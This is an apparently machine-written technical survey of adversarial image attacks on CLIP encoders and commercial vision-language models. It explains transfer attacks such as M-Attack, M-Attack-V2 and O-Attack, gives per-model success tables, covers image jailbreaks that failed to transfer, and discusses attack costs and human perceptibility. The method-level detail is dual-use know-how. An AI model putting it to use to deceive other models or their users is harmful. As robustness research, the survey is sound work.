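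### X-Transfer: one perturbation for every picture

A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that works when added to many different images. It has to generalise across pictures as well as models, which makes it a harder test of transfer. Huang and colleagues' attack, X-Transfer, looks for a pattern δ within 12/255 that minimises

average over pictures x and encoders i of cos( φᵢ(x + δ), φᵢ(x) )

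In every surrogate model, the pattern should move each picture's embedding as far as possible from its original position. The method averages the losses rather than the embeddings because different encoders produce vectors of different lengths.

Running dozens of encoders at every step is expensive, so X-Transfer keeps a pool of N encoders and uses only k of them at a time. Huang and colleagues treat the choice as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who must decide which slot machines to play without knowing which pay best. Each encoder gets the score

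Rᵢ + √( 2 ln n / nᵢ )

where Rᵢ is a running average of the loss on encoder i, nᵢ is how often the attack has chosen that encoder, and n is the total number of choices. Rᵢ is high for encoders that the pattern doesn't yet fool, and the second term is high for encoders that the attack has neglected. The attack uses the k encoders with the highest scores.

They tested the finished patterns on nine CLIP-style encoders outside the pool. Five came from OpenAI, and the others were versions of SigLIP, EVA-CLIP, CLIPA and MetaCLIP. The success rate is the relative fall in a score s:

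success = (s_clean − s_perturbed) / s_clean

An encoder whose accuracy falls from 80% to 20% therefore counts as 75%. For captions, s is the CIDEr score.

| Encoders in the pool | Zero-shot, average of 8 datasets | Zero-shot, ImageNet | LLaVA captions (COCO) | BLIP-2 captions (COCO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% | 31.2% | 9.4% | 18.9% |
| 16 | 69.2% | 56.0% | 21.0% | 44.8% |
| 32 | 73.6% | 62.8% | 24.2% | 52.9% |
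| 64 | 75.6% | 63.4% | 29.6% | 64.1% |

The best of six earlier universal attacks averaged 51.6% on the zero-shot datasets, so the objective alone, with a single surrogate, nearly matched the specialised methods. The improvement over them came from using a pool of surrogates. The gains shrank as the pool grew, as the simplified calculation suggests, with the first 15 extra encoders adding 20.8 points and the last 32 adding 2.0.

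The bandit rule helps only slightly. With a pool of 16, choosing the encoders at random gave 66.9%, 2.3 points less than the rule. The method is useful mainly because it doesn't need the whole pool at once. Using one encoder per step worked about as well as using all 16, and took 0.3 GPU-days instead of 8.0.

Under this definition of success, an encoder that falls from 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 to guessing, which scores 10%, counts as 89%. The largest pool's 87.6% on that dataset probably means that the victims were close to guessing. The three datasets that were easiest to attack, two of tiny pictures (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and one of traffic signs, raise the overall average. Over the other five, the largest pool averaged 66%. The victims were "unseen" in that their weights were not in the pool, but one of them, MetaCLIP, shared its training data with one of the encoders that the attack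 chose most often.

The effect on vision-language models was weaker and varied more. LLaVA kept about 70% of its caption score under a perturbation of 12/255, whereas a perturbation of 4/255 removed about 94% of the score when the attacker had LLaVA's own encoder and could tailor the change to each picture. Besides the attacker's lack of access to the weights, a likely reason for the gap is that X-Transfer changes CLIP's summary embedding, while LLaVA reads the patch vectors. On VizWiz, a set of blind people's questions about their own photographs, the perturbation made with the largest pool of encoders lowered accuracy by 67% for BLIP-2 but only 4% for MiniGPT-4. Enlarging the pool from 32 to 64 encoders did not strengthen the attack on any of the four models in that test.

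The perturbation patterns may help explain why transfer works. Many look like buildings mixed with nonsense text, and they become clearer as the ensemble grows, although CLIP encoders associate them with unrelated things such as cheese. Patterns made with encoders trained on satellite images resemble those images, which supports the view that models inherit shared weaknesses from their training data. Huang and colleagues found that the choice of images used to optimise the perturbation made little difference.

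### UnivIntruder: one surrogate, many kinds of victim

X-Transfer attacks relatives of CLIP, while Xu and colleagues' UnivIntruder uses a single CLIP model to attack ordinary, unrelated image classifiers. UnivIntruder is also targeted, so the same pattern must make any picture look like one class that the attacker names in words.

The attacker doesn't have the victim's training pictures and must use other public ones, which may share irrelevant traits such as a colour cast. UnivIntruder therefore works with changes in the embedding instead of the embedding itself. It compares

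φ(A(x + δ)) − φ(x) with ψ(t) − ψ(s)

where t is the target label, s the picture's own label and A a random alteration. Traits present in both versions of the picture largely cancel in the first difference. The attack raises the cosine between the two differences and lowers it for the victim's other labels, which the attacker has to know. The alterations include rotation, scaling and covering parts of the picture.

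Across 85 classifiers, the average success rate was 96.5% on CIFAR-10, 94.5% on CIFAR-100 and 67.1% on ImageNet. On ImageNet, where many classes are hard to tell apart, the target class was among the victim model's top five predictions 95.4% of the time. The success rate was 63.4% for plain vision transformers and 40.8% for Swin, a transformer variant that had resisted most earlier attacks.

These results depend on a budget of 32/255, sixteen times what defeats CLIP in a white-box attack. On CIFAR-10, the success rate fell from 96.3% at 32/255 to 92.9% at 24/255 and 71.1% at 16/255. These rates can't be compared directly with X-Transfer's, because UnivIntruder counts only pictures that end up in the chosen class. Still, the results show that a single surrogate can be enough if the attacker varies the input and accepts a larger change. Researchers have also reported success with both kinds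 of remedy on commercial products.

### Images that failed to transfer

The strongest evidence against easy transfer comes from a different kind of attack, the jailbreak, which is an input that gets a model to comply with harmful requests. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) optimised a single image to make a model comply with many different requests, then showed it to other models. They used more than 40 open vision-language models in all. The image could take any pixel values, so a tight limit on the size of the perturbation can't explain the results.

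Every image worked on the model it was made for, but none worked on any other, even when the two models shared an image encoder or a language model. Three images, each optimised against an ensemble of eight models, jailbroke all eight but no other model. Fooling eight models took about as many steps as fooling one, which Schaeffer and colleagues take to suggest that an image has so many adjustable values that eight models barely constrain it.

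The attack transferred only between nearly identical models. When models started from the same weights and differed only in some additional training data, the image raised the victims' score for harmful and helpful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the model it was made on. Further training of a model gradually removed the effect. Using an ensemble of eight nearly identical models brought transfer close to the maximum, but nothing transferred if the victim's connecting layer had first been trained separately.

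These findings are compatible with the transfer of encoder-level attacks because the two kinds of attack have different goals. In LLaVA's notation, the language model receives H = W · Z, where Z is the image features and W is the connecting matrix. An attacker who wants any wrong description only has to move Z far from its original value, and a different W will still pass on a large change. A jailbreak has to change H in a particular way that makes one language model comply. Another model with the same encoder gets the same Z, but its own W turns that into a different H. This explains why sharing an encoder didn't help jailbreaks transfer, and why training the connecting layer separately blocked transfer altogether.

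Whether a perturbation transfers probably depends more on the attacker's goal than on which part of the model it was optimised through. Schlarmann and colleagues also optimised their caption attacks through a whole vision-language model, and those still did severe damage when moved between OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, which share an encoder but not a language model. UnivIntruder's target is something a picture can show, such as a hen. There is reason to expect models trained on similar pictures to recognise a hen in similar ways, but no comparable reason to expect the same pixels to make them comply with a request.

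*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) gives this a mathematical form. Suppose one network computes w · φ(x), and a second computes exactly the same outputs from internal features rotated by a matrix Q. A change to the picture affects both networks equally, but a change δ made directly to the internal features has effect w · δ in the first and w · Qδ in the second. If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, the share of the effect that carries over averages zero, and its typical size is about √(2/(πH)). For 4,096 dimensions, the length of LLaVA's word vectors, that is about 1.2%, and half the time the effect is reversed.

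The same pattern appeared in ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Perturbations of the pixels transferred well, while perturbations of the internal features mostly didn't. Gupta and colleagues argue that a language model's real input is text, and that an image acts more like a change to the model's internal features. Text jailbreaks did transfer between the same kind of vision-language models, though success rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the model attacked.

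The analogy is imperfect because all these models receive the same pixels, and encoder-level attacks on those pixels transfer. It better describes what the connecting layer does. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation, and they tested only models with a separate encoder and connecting layer.

The negative result also has exceptions. Gupta and colleagues found that image-side jailbreaks can transfer when the models' internal representations are similar enough at the point of attack, although they altered internal features rather than a picture that someone could upload. Schaeffer and colleagues had not ruled out transferable jailbreaks. They reported that serious efforts mostly failed, and said that a better optimisation method might change the outcome. Their findings are least reassuring for a company that lightly fine-tunes a public vision-language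 model, because the images did transfer between nearly identical models, and the company's product may be that close to the original.

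## Do perturbations made on open models fool commercial ones?

Perturbations made on open models usually fool commercial ones if the aim is to make the model describe the wrong picture. The best attacks of late 2026 succeed more than half the time on nearly every commercial model in the published tests, without access to the model's weights.

In most of these tests, the attacker chooses a source picture and a target picture, then perturbs the source until several open encoders give it an embedding close to the target's. The researchers then ask the commercial model to describe the perturbed picture. The attack succeeds if a language model judges this description similar enough to the commercial model's description of the target. Attacks of this kind, which target how a model interprets a picture's content, also transferred between open models, unlike jailbreaks. The 2025 and 2026 success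 rates below are for a perturbation budget of 16/255, eight times what defeats CLIP in a white-box attack, and they fall at smaller budgets.

### From AttackVLM to M-Attack

AttackVLM (2023) pioneered targeted transfer attacks on vision-language models, using CLIP and a similar model, BLIP, as surrogates. The attack worked better when it matched the perturbed picture to a target picture rather than a target text. The modality gap probably explains this, since a chatbot's language model was trained to take picture embeddings as input, not caption embeddings.

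In the same year, Dong and colleagues tested Google's chatbot Bard. Their attack, SSA-CWA, used an ensemble of surrogate models and an optimiser that favours flat regions of the loss. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attack succeeded on 22% of pictures and that Bard rejected another 5%.

Li and colleagues compared their own attack, M-Attack, with the earlier ones on the commercial models of early 2025, using 100 pairs of images. AnyAttack, which they also tested, trains a network on a large collection of images to generate the perturbations.

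| Attack | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM (best of three surrogates) | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| SSA-CWA | 9% | 4% | 5% |
| AnyAttack | 42% | 48% | 23% |
| M-Attack | 95% | 78% | 29% |

M-Attack also succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-4.5 and 37% on Claude 3.7. Its three surrogates were all versions of CLIP, so a better choice of surrogates doesn't explain its improvement over other attacks.

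### Why matching regions works better than matching whole pictures

Most earlier attacks compared whole pictures. With s for the source, t for the target and fᵢ for surrogate i, they maximised

average over i of cos( fᵢ(s + δ), fᵢ(t) )

M-Attack takes a random region of each picture at every step, enlarges it to full size and compares the regions instead:

average over i, A and B of cos( fᵢ(A(s + δ)), fᵢ(B(t)) )

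where A and B are the random choices of region.

The first objective lets the optimisation spread a faint pattern over the picture in any way that works on the surrogates. Li and colleagues found that the perturbations in failed attacks had almost uniformly distributed values and no clear shapes. These perturbations still had some effect on commercial models, which often gave vague answers. When SSA-CWA failed, 21% of GPT-4o's descriptions and 75% of Gemini 2.0's contained words such as "blurry" or "abstract".

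When a random region of the picture has to resemble the target by itself, each part must contain some of the target's content, and the parts must fit together because the regions overlap. The perturbation therefore contains recognisable shapes rather than a diffuse pattern. The shapes are most refined near the centre, which most regions include. Encoders trained on different data all have to recognise the main objects in a picture, so a shape is more likely to transfer than a texture that only the surrogates respond to.

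Matching whole pictures gave the highest similarity to the target on the surrogates but the lowest success rate on the commercial models, which suggests that the perturbations overfit the surrogates. Using the whole target picture instead of regions of it made little difference, but using the whole source picture made most attacks fail. Random colour changes were a poor substitute for regions, so variety alone doesn't explain the benefit of using regions. Replacing the ensemble with a single surrogate reduced success by about 40%.

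### M-Attack-V2 and the change of generation

M-Attack's optimisation was very inefficient because successive steps pushed the perturbation in almost unrelated directions. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the gradients from two random regions of the same picture. When the regions overlapped by less than 80%, the cosine between their gradients was under 0.1. Moving a region by a few pixels changes the contents of every patch in a vision transformer's grid, which changes the gradient. The gradients of a ResNet-50, which has no such grid, stayed consistent.

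M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients from K regions before each step. If a single region's gradient has variance σ², and the average correlation between regions is ρ, the variance of the average is at most

σ²/K + ρσ²(K − 1)/K

With ρ = 0.1, averaging five regions cuts the variance to 28% of its original value, and no number of regions can guarantee less than 10%. M-Attack-V2 also aims at both the target and a few similar pictures. M-Attack used heavily cropped versions of the target, which can differ from it in meaning.

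The first version of the paper, from February 2026, reports 100% success on GPT-5, 30% on Claude 4 and 97% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 98%, 8% and 83% for M-Attack. The latest revision tests newer models, most of them on 1,000 pairs of pictures as well as the usual 100. A dash in the table below marks a model that wasn't in the 1,000-pair test.

| Provider | Model | M-Attack-V2, 100 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 1,000 pairs |
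|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 100% | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 60% | 53% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol | 61% | 52% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Luna | 76% | 61% |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 30% | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | – |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | – |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95% | 88% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 98% | 97% |

OpenAI's models became harder to fool, Anthropic's became much easier to fool, and Google's hardly changed. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4o judged the older models' answers and GPT-6.1 Sol judged the newer models' answers, and because it compares a Pro model with a Flash model. But the change of judge can't easily explain both a fall of 40 points for OpenAI and a rise of 67 for Anthropic, since a stricter or more lenient judge should move both in the same direction.

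Small differences in the table mean very little, because with 100 pairs a rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Elsewhere in the same paper, apparently identical tests of M-Attack-V2 gave 68% and 69% on GPT-6 Astra, and 58% and 72% on GPT-6 Luna. The 1,000-pair results are more reliable where they exist, and all five are lower than the 100-pair ones.

### Two stronger attacks under a stricter rule

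Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, provide a cleaner comparison between generations, since they used 1,000 pairs per model, one judge and one rule throughout. The rule is stricter, requiring a similarity score of at least 0.5 where M-Attack-V2's own tests required 0.3. (How much this matters belongs to the next section.)

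The IAU-FOA attack matches the patch vectors as well as the summary embedding. It groups the patches of each picture into clusters, then decides which source cluster should move towards which target cluster using optimal transport, a method for pairing two collections with the smallest total mismatch. Clusters without a good counterpart count for less. The attack also varies brightness and colour balance at each step so that the perturbation doesn't depend on exact pixel values.

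| Model | M-Attack-V2 | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.3% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.5% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 81.2% |

IAU-FOA fooled the five newest models in the study (Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and three versions of GPT-5.6) 66.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.7% for M-Attack-V2. OpenAI's models again became harder to fool from one release to the next, while Google's became slightly easier. Claude Opus 5 was a little harder to fool than Opus 4.8, but both were easier to fool than any of OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models seem to have become much easier to fool earlier, between Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. M-Attack-V2 fooled Claude 4 only 30% of the time under the lenient rule, but it fooled Sonnet 4.6 63% of the time under the strict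 one.

The broadest study is *One Attack to Fool Them All*, in which Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models. Their attack, O-Attack, starts from the observation that a surrogate's last layer is not necessarily the one that most resembles the victim. They measured resemblance with centred kernel alignment. If X and Y hold the features of the same pictures at two layers, with the averages subtracted, it equals

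‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 1 when the two layers arrange the pictures in the same way, even if one arrangement is a rotated or rescaled copy of the other. Some earlier layers of a large CLIP encoder matched the open model InternVL-3.5 better than the final layers did.

O-Attack therefore matches the target at several late layers, guided by text descriptions of both pictures. While it runs, it randomly disables parts of the surrogates and penalises perturbations that work much better on some surrogates than on others. Its average success rate was 77.1% on ten models that the paper calls frontier commercial, although it describes several of them as open-weight, and 81.7% on the other 14. The average was 81% on the four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

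O-Attack scored 77.2% on GPT-5.4, ten points more than IAU-FOA, but this doesn't show that it is the better attack. Both teams also ran an older attack, MPCAttack, with nominally the same surrogates, budget and pass mark. Nie and colleagues got 43.5% on GPT-5.4 and 76.7% on Claude 4.6, while Jia and colleagues got 39.0% on GPT-5.4 and 62.1% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, probably the same model. So differences between laboratories can be as large as differences between attacks. Results are even harder to compare when the scoring rule and surrogates change. AnyAttack fooled GPT-6 Astra 22% of the time in Zhao and colleagues' larger test, but GPT-5.5 less than 1% of the time in Jia and colleagues'.

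The perturbations cause wrong answers to specific questions as well as wrong descriptions. When Nie and colleagues asked six models such questions about pictures, O-Attack lowered average accuracy from 60.7% to 16.1%. The attacks also work on images other than everyday photographs. M-Attack-V2 fooled Claude 3.7 on 73% of satellite images and 83% of chest X-rays, compared with 67% of ordinary pictures.

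### Reasoning doesn't help

Reasoning before answering gave models little protection against M-Attack in Li and colleagues' tests. The attack succeeded 94% of the time on o1, OpenAI's early reasoning model, and 95% of the time on GPT-4o. On Claude 3.7, it succeeded 35% of the time with extended thinking and 37% without it. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because reasoning takes place in text, while the reasoning and ordinary versions of a model probably share similar vision components. Longer reasoning would then start from the same faulty features.

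In later tests, too, more reasoning effort did not clearly make the attacks less successful. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on GPT-5 in 100%, 96% and 99% of cases at low, medium and high reasoning effort. O-Attack's success rate on GPT-5.5 rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% at high effort, a small difference that may be due to chance.

OpenAI's o3 can also manipulate a picture while it reasons. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, it described the centre of a perturbed picture as uncertain and zoomed in, but its final answer was still close to the target. Zooming in gives the encoder a region of the same perturbed picture, and M-Attack-V2 optimises its perturbations to work on regions.

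### Why do the providers differ?

No outsider knows for certain, because the providers keep their encoders secret. There are some clues, and the clearest concerns Claude's apparent resistance to these perturbations in 2025.

Zhao and colleagues compared pairs of surrogates that cut pictures into patches of different sizes. Attacks made on two CLIP encoders with large patches succeeded against Claude 3.7 70% of the time, while those made on two with small patches succeeded 6% of the time. Small patches worked better against GPT-4o (94%, versus 79% for large patches) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (92% versus 59%). Claude 3.7 was therefore not generally robust, and much of its resistance came from a poor match with the surrogates that attackers were using.

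The same paper's component tests support this. M-Attack-V2 still fooled Claude 3.7 in 62% of attempts with both of its main ideas switched off, compared with 67% for the full method and 35% for the original M-Attack. Most of the gain on that model must have come from the other changes, mainly the choice of surrogates and the optimiser.

When Zhao and colleagues added DINOv2 and a small InternVL3 model to their CLIP surrogates, the attack success rate rose from 60% to 73% on GPT-6 Astra, from 61% to 75% on GPT-6.1 Sol and from 76% to 83% on GPT-6 Luna. This suggests that the GPT-6 encoder has less in common with CLIP than its predecessors did, as one would expect if OpenAI had trained its own from scratch or heavily updated a pretrained one. But OpenAI could also have lowered the success rate by training the model on perturbed images or changing how the service resizes and filters uploads,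 and the results in these papers don't distinguish between these explanations.

Sensitivity to brightness and colour also varies between models. Removing IAU-FOA's brightness and colour variations cut its success rate in a 100-pair test from 81% to 50% on GPT-5.4 and from 89% to 63% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 85% to 77% on Gemini 3.5 Flash. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 is an unexplained exception. O-Attack fooled it 49% of the time, while none of the six older attacks succeeded more than 23% of the time.

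How well a provider's past models resisted these attacks is therefore a poor guide to how well its next model will. Claude was the hardest of the major commercial models to fool in 2025 and one of the easiest in 2026. When a new encoder lowers the attacks' success rate, attackers can recover much of the loss by switching to different surrogate models.

### What an attack costs

An attacker can make the picture with some open encoders and a graphics card, without the victim's weights or an account with the provider. Zhao and colleagues report that on one high-end consumer card, SSA-CWA takes about nine minutes per picture, M-Attack takes 22 seconds, and a light version of M-Attack-V2 takes 24. For the strongest settings, Nie and colleagues measured about 283 seconds for the full M-Attack-V2 and 245 for O-Attack on the same type of card. With O-Attack, one card can produce about 350 pictures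 a day.

Adding surrogates raises the success rate considerably at first, but the gain soon levels off. O-Attack's average success rate across six models was 60% with one surrogate, 81.4% with three and 82.2% with four.

The attacks make no queries when perturbing a given picture, but the researchers queried commercial models many times while developing their methods. Jia and colleagues chose IAU-FOA's settings by trying them on 100 pairs against six commercial models. The finished attack scored 85.5% on those pairs and 75.0% on 1,000 pairs with the same six models. On the five newer models, which were not used for tuning, it scored 66.7%. Someone who reuses a published attack benefits from that testing without repeating it, but should expect a result closer to 66.7% on a new model.

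M-Attack-V2 fools GPT-6 Astra with 53% of its perturbed pictures. An attacker can't reliably tell from the surrogates which ones will work, because a picture that matches closely on the surrogates can still transfer poorly. Sending a picture to the victim model once gives a good indication. If failures were independent, at least one of four different pictures would succeed about 95% of the time. They probably aren't independent, because some targets are harder than others, and Zhao and colleagues found that successful attacks tended to have neat, centred targets. An attacker who can choose among many pictures therefore has a much easier task than one who must alter a specific photograph.

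## Are the perturbations really invisible, and how is success counted?

The perturbations that defeat CLIP in white-box tests are too faint for a user to notice, but those that fool commercial models are often visible to someone who looks for them. Schlarmann and colleagues judge perturbations of 2/255 to be completely imperceptible and say that a user who pays close attention could notice one of 4/255, though they did not test this on viewers. Most attacks on commercial models use 16/255.

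### What viewers notice

Zhao and colleagues ran two small human studies of M-Attack-V2. In the first, participants saw 50 pictures, half of them perturbed, and labelled each as perturbed or clean.

| Budget | Perturbed pictures spotted | Clean pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 42% | 2% |
| 8/255 | 27.4% | 6.9% |

Zhao and colleagues point out that 58% of the perturbed pictures at 16/255 escaped people who were looking for them. But the participants almost never flagged a clean picture, so they probably spoke up only when they were sure. Signal detection theory separates how well people see a difference from how willing they are to report it. Its measure of visibility is

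d′ = z(share spotted) − z(share wrongly flagged)

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, and a d′ of 0 means guessing. The result is about 1.85 at 16/255 and 0.88 at 8/255. By this model, equally sharp-eyed viewers with no preference for either answer would spot about 82% of the perturbed pictures at 16/255 and 67% at 8/255, but would also wrongly flag 18% and 33% of the clean ones. This is a rough estimate from group averages. It also says little about ordinary users, who have no reason to look.

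The second study compared four attacks, each with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Ten participants each saw 40 pictures and picked the 20 that looked most perturbed. The researchers told them that half were perturbed, although all of them were, so the results only rank the attacks by visibility. Participants picked 84% of AnyAttack's pictures, 54% of SSA-CWA's, 32% of M-Attack-V2's and 30% of M-Attack's. Attacks with the same budget can differ greatly in visibility, and in this test the two most effective attacks were also the least visible.

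### Small effects on people

Adversarial examples do not have to be invisible. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that the usual definition requires only that the model makes a mistake. They deliberately used a noticeable perturbation budget of 32/255 and flashed each picture for about 63 milliseconds, and found that perturbations that fool neural networks also influenced people.

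In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report an experiment of the same design. People's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher when the perturbation pushed a picture towards the wrong answer than when the same pattern was upside down. Part of this difference may be because the pattern hid important details.

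Their later experiments had no time limit and used budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. In one, participants saw two copies of the same picture, such as an omelette, each perturbed towards a different class, and were asked which looked more like a cat. At 2/255, people chose the copy perturbed towards the class they were asked about 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A neural network not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. The effect on people grew with the budget, but they still made few errors when classifying single pictures, even at 16/255.

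Dujmović and colleagues are more sceptical. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, they found that people and networks agreed at near-chance levels once they controlled for the choice of images and the answer options. They were criticising earlier experiments, in which the alterations were not subtle. The omelette test partly addresses their criticism, because people chose differently between the same two copies when the question changed. Either way, an effect of two percentage points does not change what a person would say is in the picture.

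### Why pixel limits measure visibility poorly

The l-infinity limit applies only to the largest change to any single value. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) notes that changing one pixel by 100 levels therefore counts the same as changing every pixel by 100 levels.

The limit can also be far too strict. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes that people can barely see a slight shift or rotation of a picture, even though it changes the pixel values by a large distance. If a black-and-white edge moves by one pixel, some values change by the full 255 levels. Pixel norms also weight all pixels equally, although the same noise is easier to see in a clear sky than in grass.

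The average change over all pixels doesn't reliably show how visible a perturbation is. Zhao and colleagues measured an average change per value of about 15 levels for SSA-CWA and about 14 for AnyAttack, yet participants picked AnyAttack's pictures far more often. Li and colleagues attribute AnyAttack's visibility to a noticeable, template-like pattern.

Perceptual measures try to match human judgement more closely. One of them, LPIPS, compares the internal activations that two pictures produce in a neural network:

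d(x, x′) = ‖a(x) − a(x′)‖

where a(x) is the list of activations from several layers, suitably scaled. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tested this distance against human judgements of several kinds of attack, including ones that warp or recolour the picture. The version based on AlexNet, an early image classifier, was the best of those tested. A measure like this lets researchers compare very different attacks at the same level of visibility, which no pixel budget can do.

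Even the best available measure of how visible a perturbation is may still be poor. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) found in a behavioural study that neither pixel norms nor distances based on deep networks matched human perception. It also surveyed 32 earlier papers, 27 of which used pixel norms in their attacks, half of those because other papers did. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) provides a public database of human ratings for testing alternatives and uses it to evaluate 15 of them.

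Attackers can fool learned measures too. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that imperceptible perturbations often reverse these measures' ranking of which of two pictures is closer to a third, and Croce and colleagues found the same with CLIP and DINO. An attacker who optimises against such a measure could find a picture that scores as unchanged but looks wrong to a person, so for now any claim that a perturbation is invisible needs to be tested on people.

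### What a smaller budget does to the results

Success on commercial models falls steeply as the perturbation gets fainter. The first three rows below are M-Attack results from Li and colleagues, and the rest are M-Attack-V2 results from Zhao and colleagues, all on 100 pairs of pictures.

| Model | 16/255 | 8/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 82% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 78% | 46% | 11% |
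| Claude 3.5 | 29% | 5% | 1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68% | 44% | 13% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64% | 51% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94% | 69% | 20% |
| Grok 4.7 | 100% | 98% | 57% |

Only Grok 4.7 fails more than half the time under perturbations of up to 4/255, the level at which Schlarmann and colleagues think an attentive user might start to notice them. In white-box tests, CLIP fails completely at 2/255.

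An attacker who needs to deceive both the model and a suspicious viewer gains less from a large perturbation budget than the table suggests. At 16/255, M-Attack-V2 fools GPT-6 Astra 68% of the time, and participants missed 58% of the perturbed pictures. If fooling the model and escaping the viewer were independent, about 39% of pictures would do both, compared with 32% at 8/255. They may not be independent, since a perturbation with clearer shapes could be both more effective and easier to see.

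### Two ways to count a success

Li and colleagues score each attack in two ways. For the similarity score, GPT-4o compares the attacked model's descriptions of the perturbed and target pictures on a scale from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.3 counts as a success. They instruct GPT-4o to ignore fine details and to treat 0.3 to 0.5 as "related but not highly similar".

For the keyword score, the researchers label each target picture by hand with a few keywords, and GPT-4o checks which of these, or close synonyms, appear in the description of the perturbed picture. They count successes at three thresholds, which require matching a quarter, half or all of the keywords.

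Suppose an attacker has perturbed a photograph of a bus, and the target shows a child eating cake, with the keywords "kid", "eating" and "cake". The table applies both rules to four invented descriptions of the perturbed photograph. The similarity scores are estimates based on the instructions given to GPT-4o.

| Description of the perturbed picture | Similarity score | Above 0.3? | Keywords matched | Strictest keyword rule passed |
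|---|---|---|---|---|
| A table laid for a birthday party | 0.3–0.5 | Yes | 0 of 3 | None |
| A child in a playground | 0.5–0.7 | Yes | 1 of 3 | A quarter |
| A boy eating a sandwich | 0.5–0.7 | Yes | 2 of 3 | Half |
| A toddler biting into a slice of cake | 0.9–1.0 | Yes | 3 of 3 | All |

All four count as successes under the similarity rule, but only the last passes the strict keyword rule. M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o also varies with the rule. It is 95% by similarity, 82% when a quarter of the keywords must match, 54% when half must match and 13% when all must match. So at least 13 of the 100 pictures passed the similarity rule without matching a quarter of their keywords.

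The 13% is not the true success rate either. If a model describes a picture of a bus as a boy eating a sandwich, the user has been misled, but the attack fails the strict rule because the word "cake" is missing. A model may also leave out a keyword when it describes the real target picture, so even a perfect attack could fail the strict rule. Some loose matches are probably coincidences, since AttackVLM barely works on GPT-4o but passed the quarter rule on 8% of pictures at all three budgets.

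Both rules test only for the target. A description that mentions the bus as well as the child and the cake can still count as a success, and a completely wrong description counts as a failure if it is unrelated to the target. These success rates therefore don't measure how often a perturbation makes the model wrong.

The pass mark for similarity also makes a large difference. With 1,000 pairs of pictures, Li and colleagues report these success rates for M-Attack:

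| Pass mark | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86.8% | 76.3% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 61.4% | 44.4% | 5.5% |
| 0.7 | 39.9% | 28.4% | 3.1% |
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 2.2% | 0.5% |

Raising the pass mark from 0.3 to 0.5, the value Jia and colleagues use, lowers the success rate by 25 points on GPT-4o and by 32 on Gemini 2.0. It also changes which attack scores higher on Claude 3.5, where AnyAttack is slightly ahead of M-Attack at 0.3 (21.1% against 19.4%) but behind at 0.5 (4.6% against 5.5%).

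Newer attacks do better under the strict rule, which requires matching every keyword. M-Attack-V2 did so on 48% of pictures with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 20% with GPT-6 Astra, so a lenient threshold doesn't fully explain its high similarity scores on Claude.

### Weak attacks make models look robust

Schlarmann and colleagues' targeted attack on LLaVA-1.5 succeeded 100% of the time at 2/255 with 10,000 optimisation steps, but only 59.3% of the time with 500. With 500 steps, it still worked on all 25 pictures when the target sentence was an insult, but on only 7 when it was a command for an e-mail tool. A tester who ran only 500 steps and tried only the command would have concluded that such attacks fail on LLaVA 72% of the time. At 4/255, 500 steps were enough for every target sentence.

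The error can be much larger for defended models, where an accurate result matters most. Schlarmann and colleagues compared their attack with the older one from Schlarmann and Hein, using OpenFlamingo's caption scores at 2/255. With the original CLIP encoder, the model scored 5.7 under the older attack and 1.3 under the newer one, so it failed under both. With an encoder trained to resist perturbations, it scored 67.9 and 30.4, so the older attack made the defended model look more than twice as robust as the newer one did. The older attack also took over five hours, compared with 40 minutes for the newer one, so a longer running time doesn't guarantee a stronger test.

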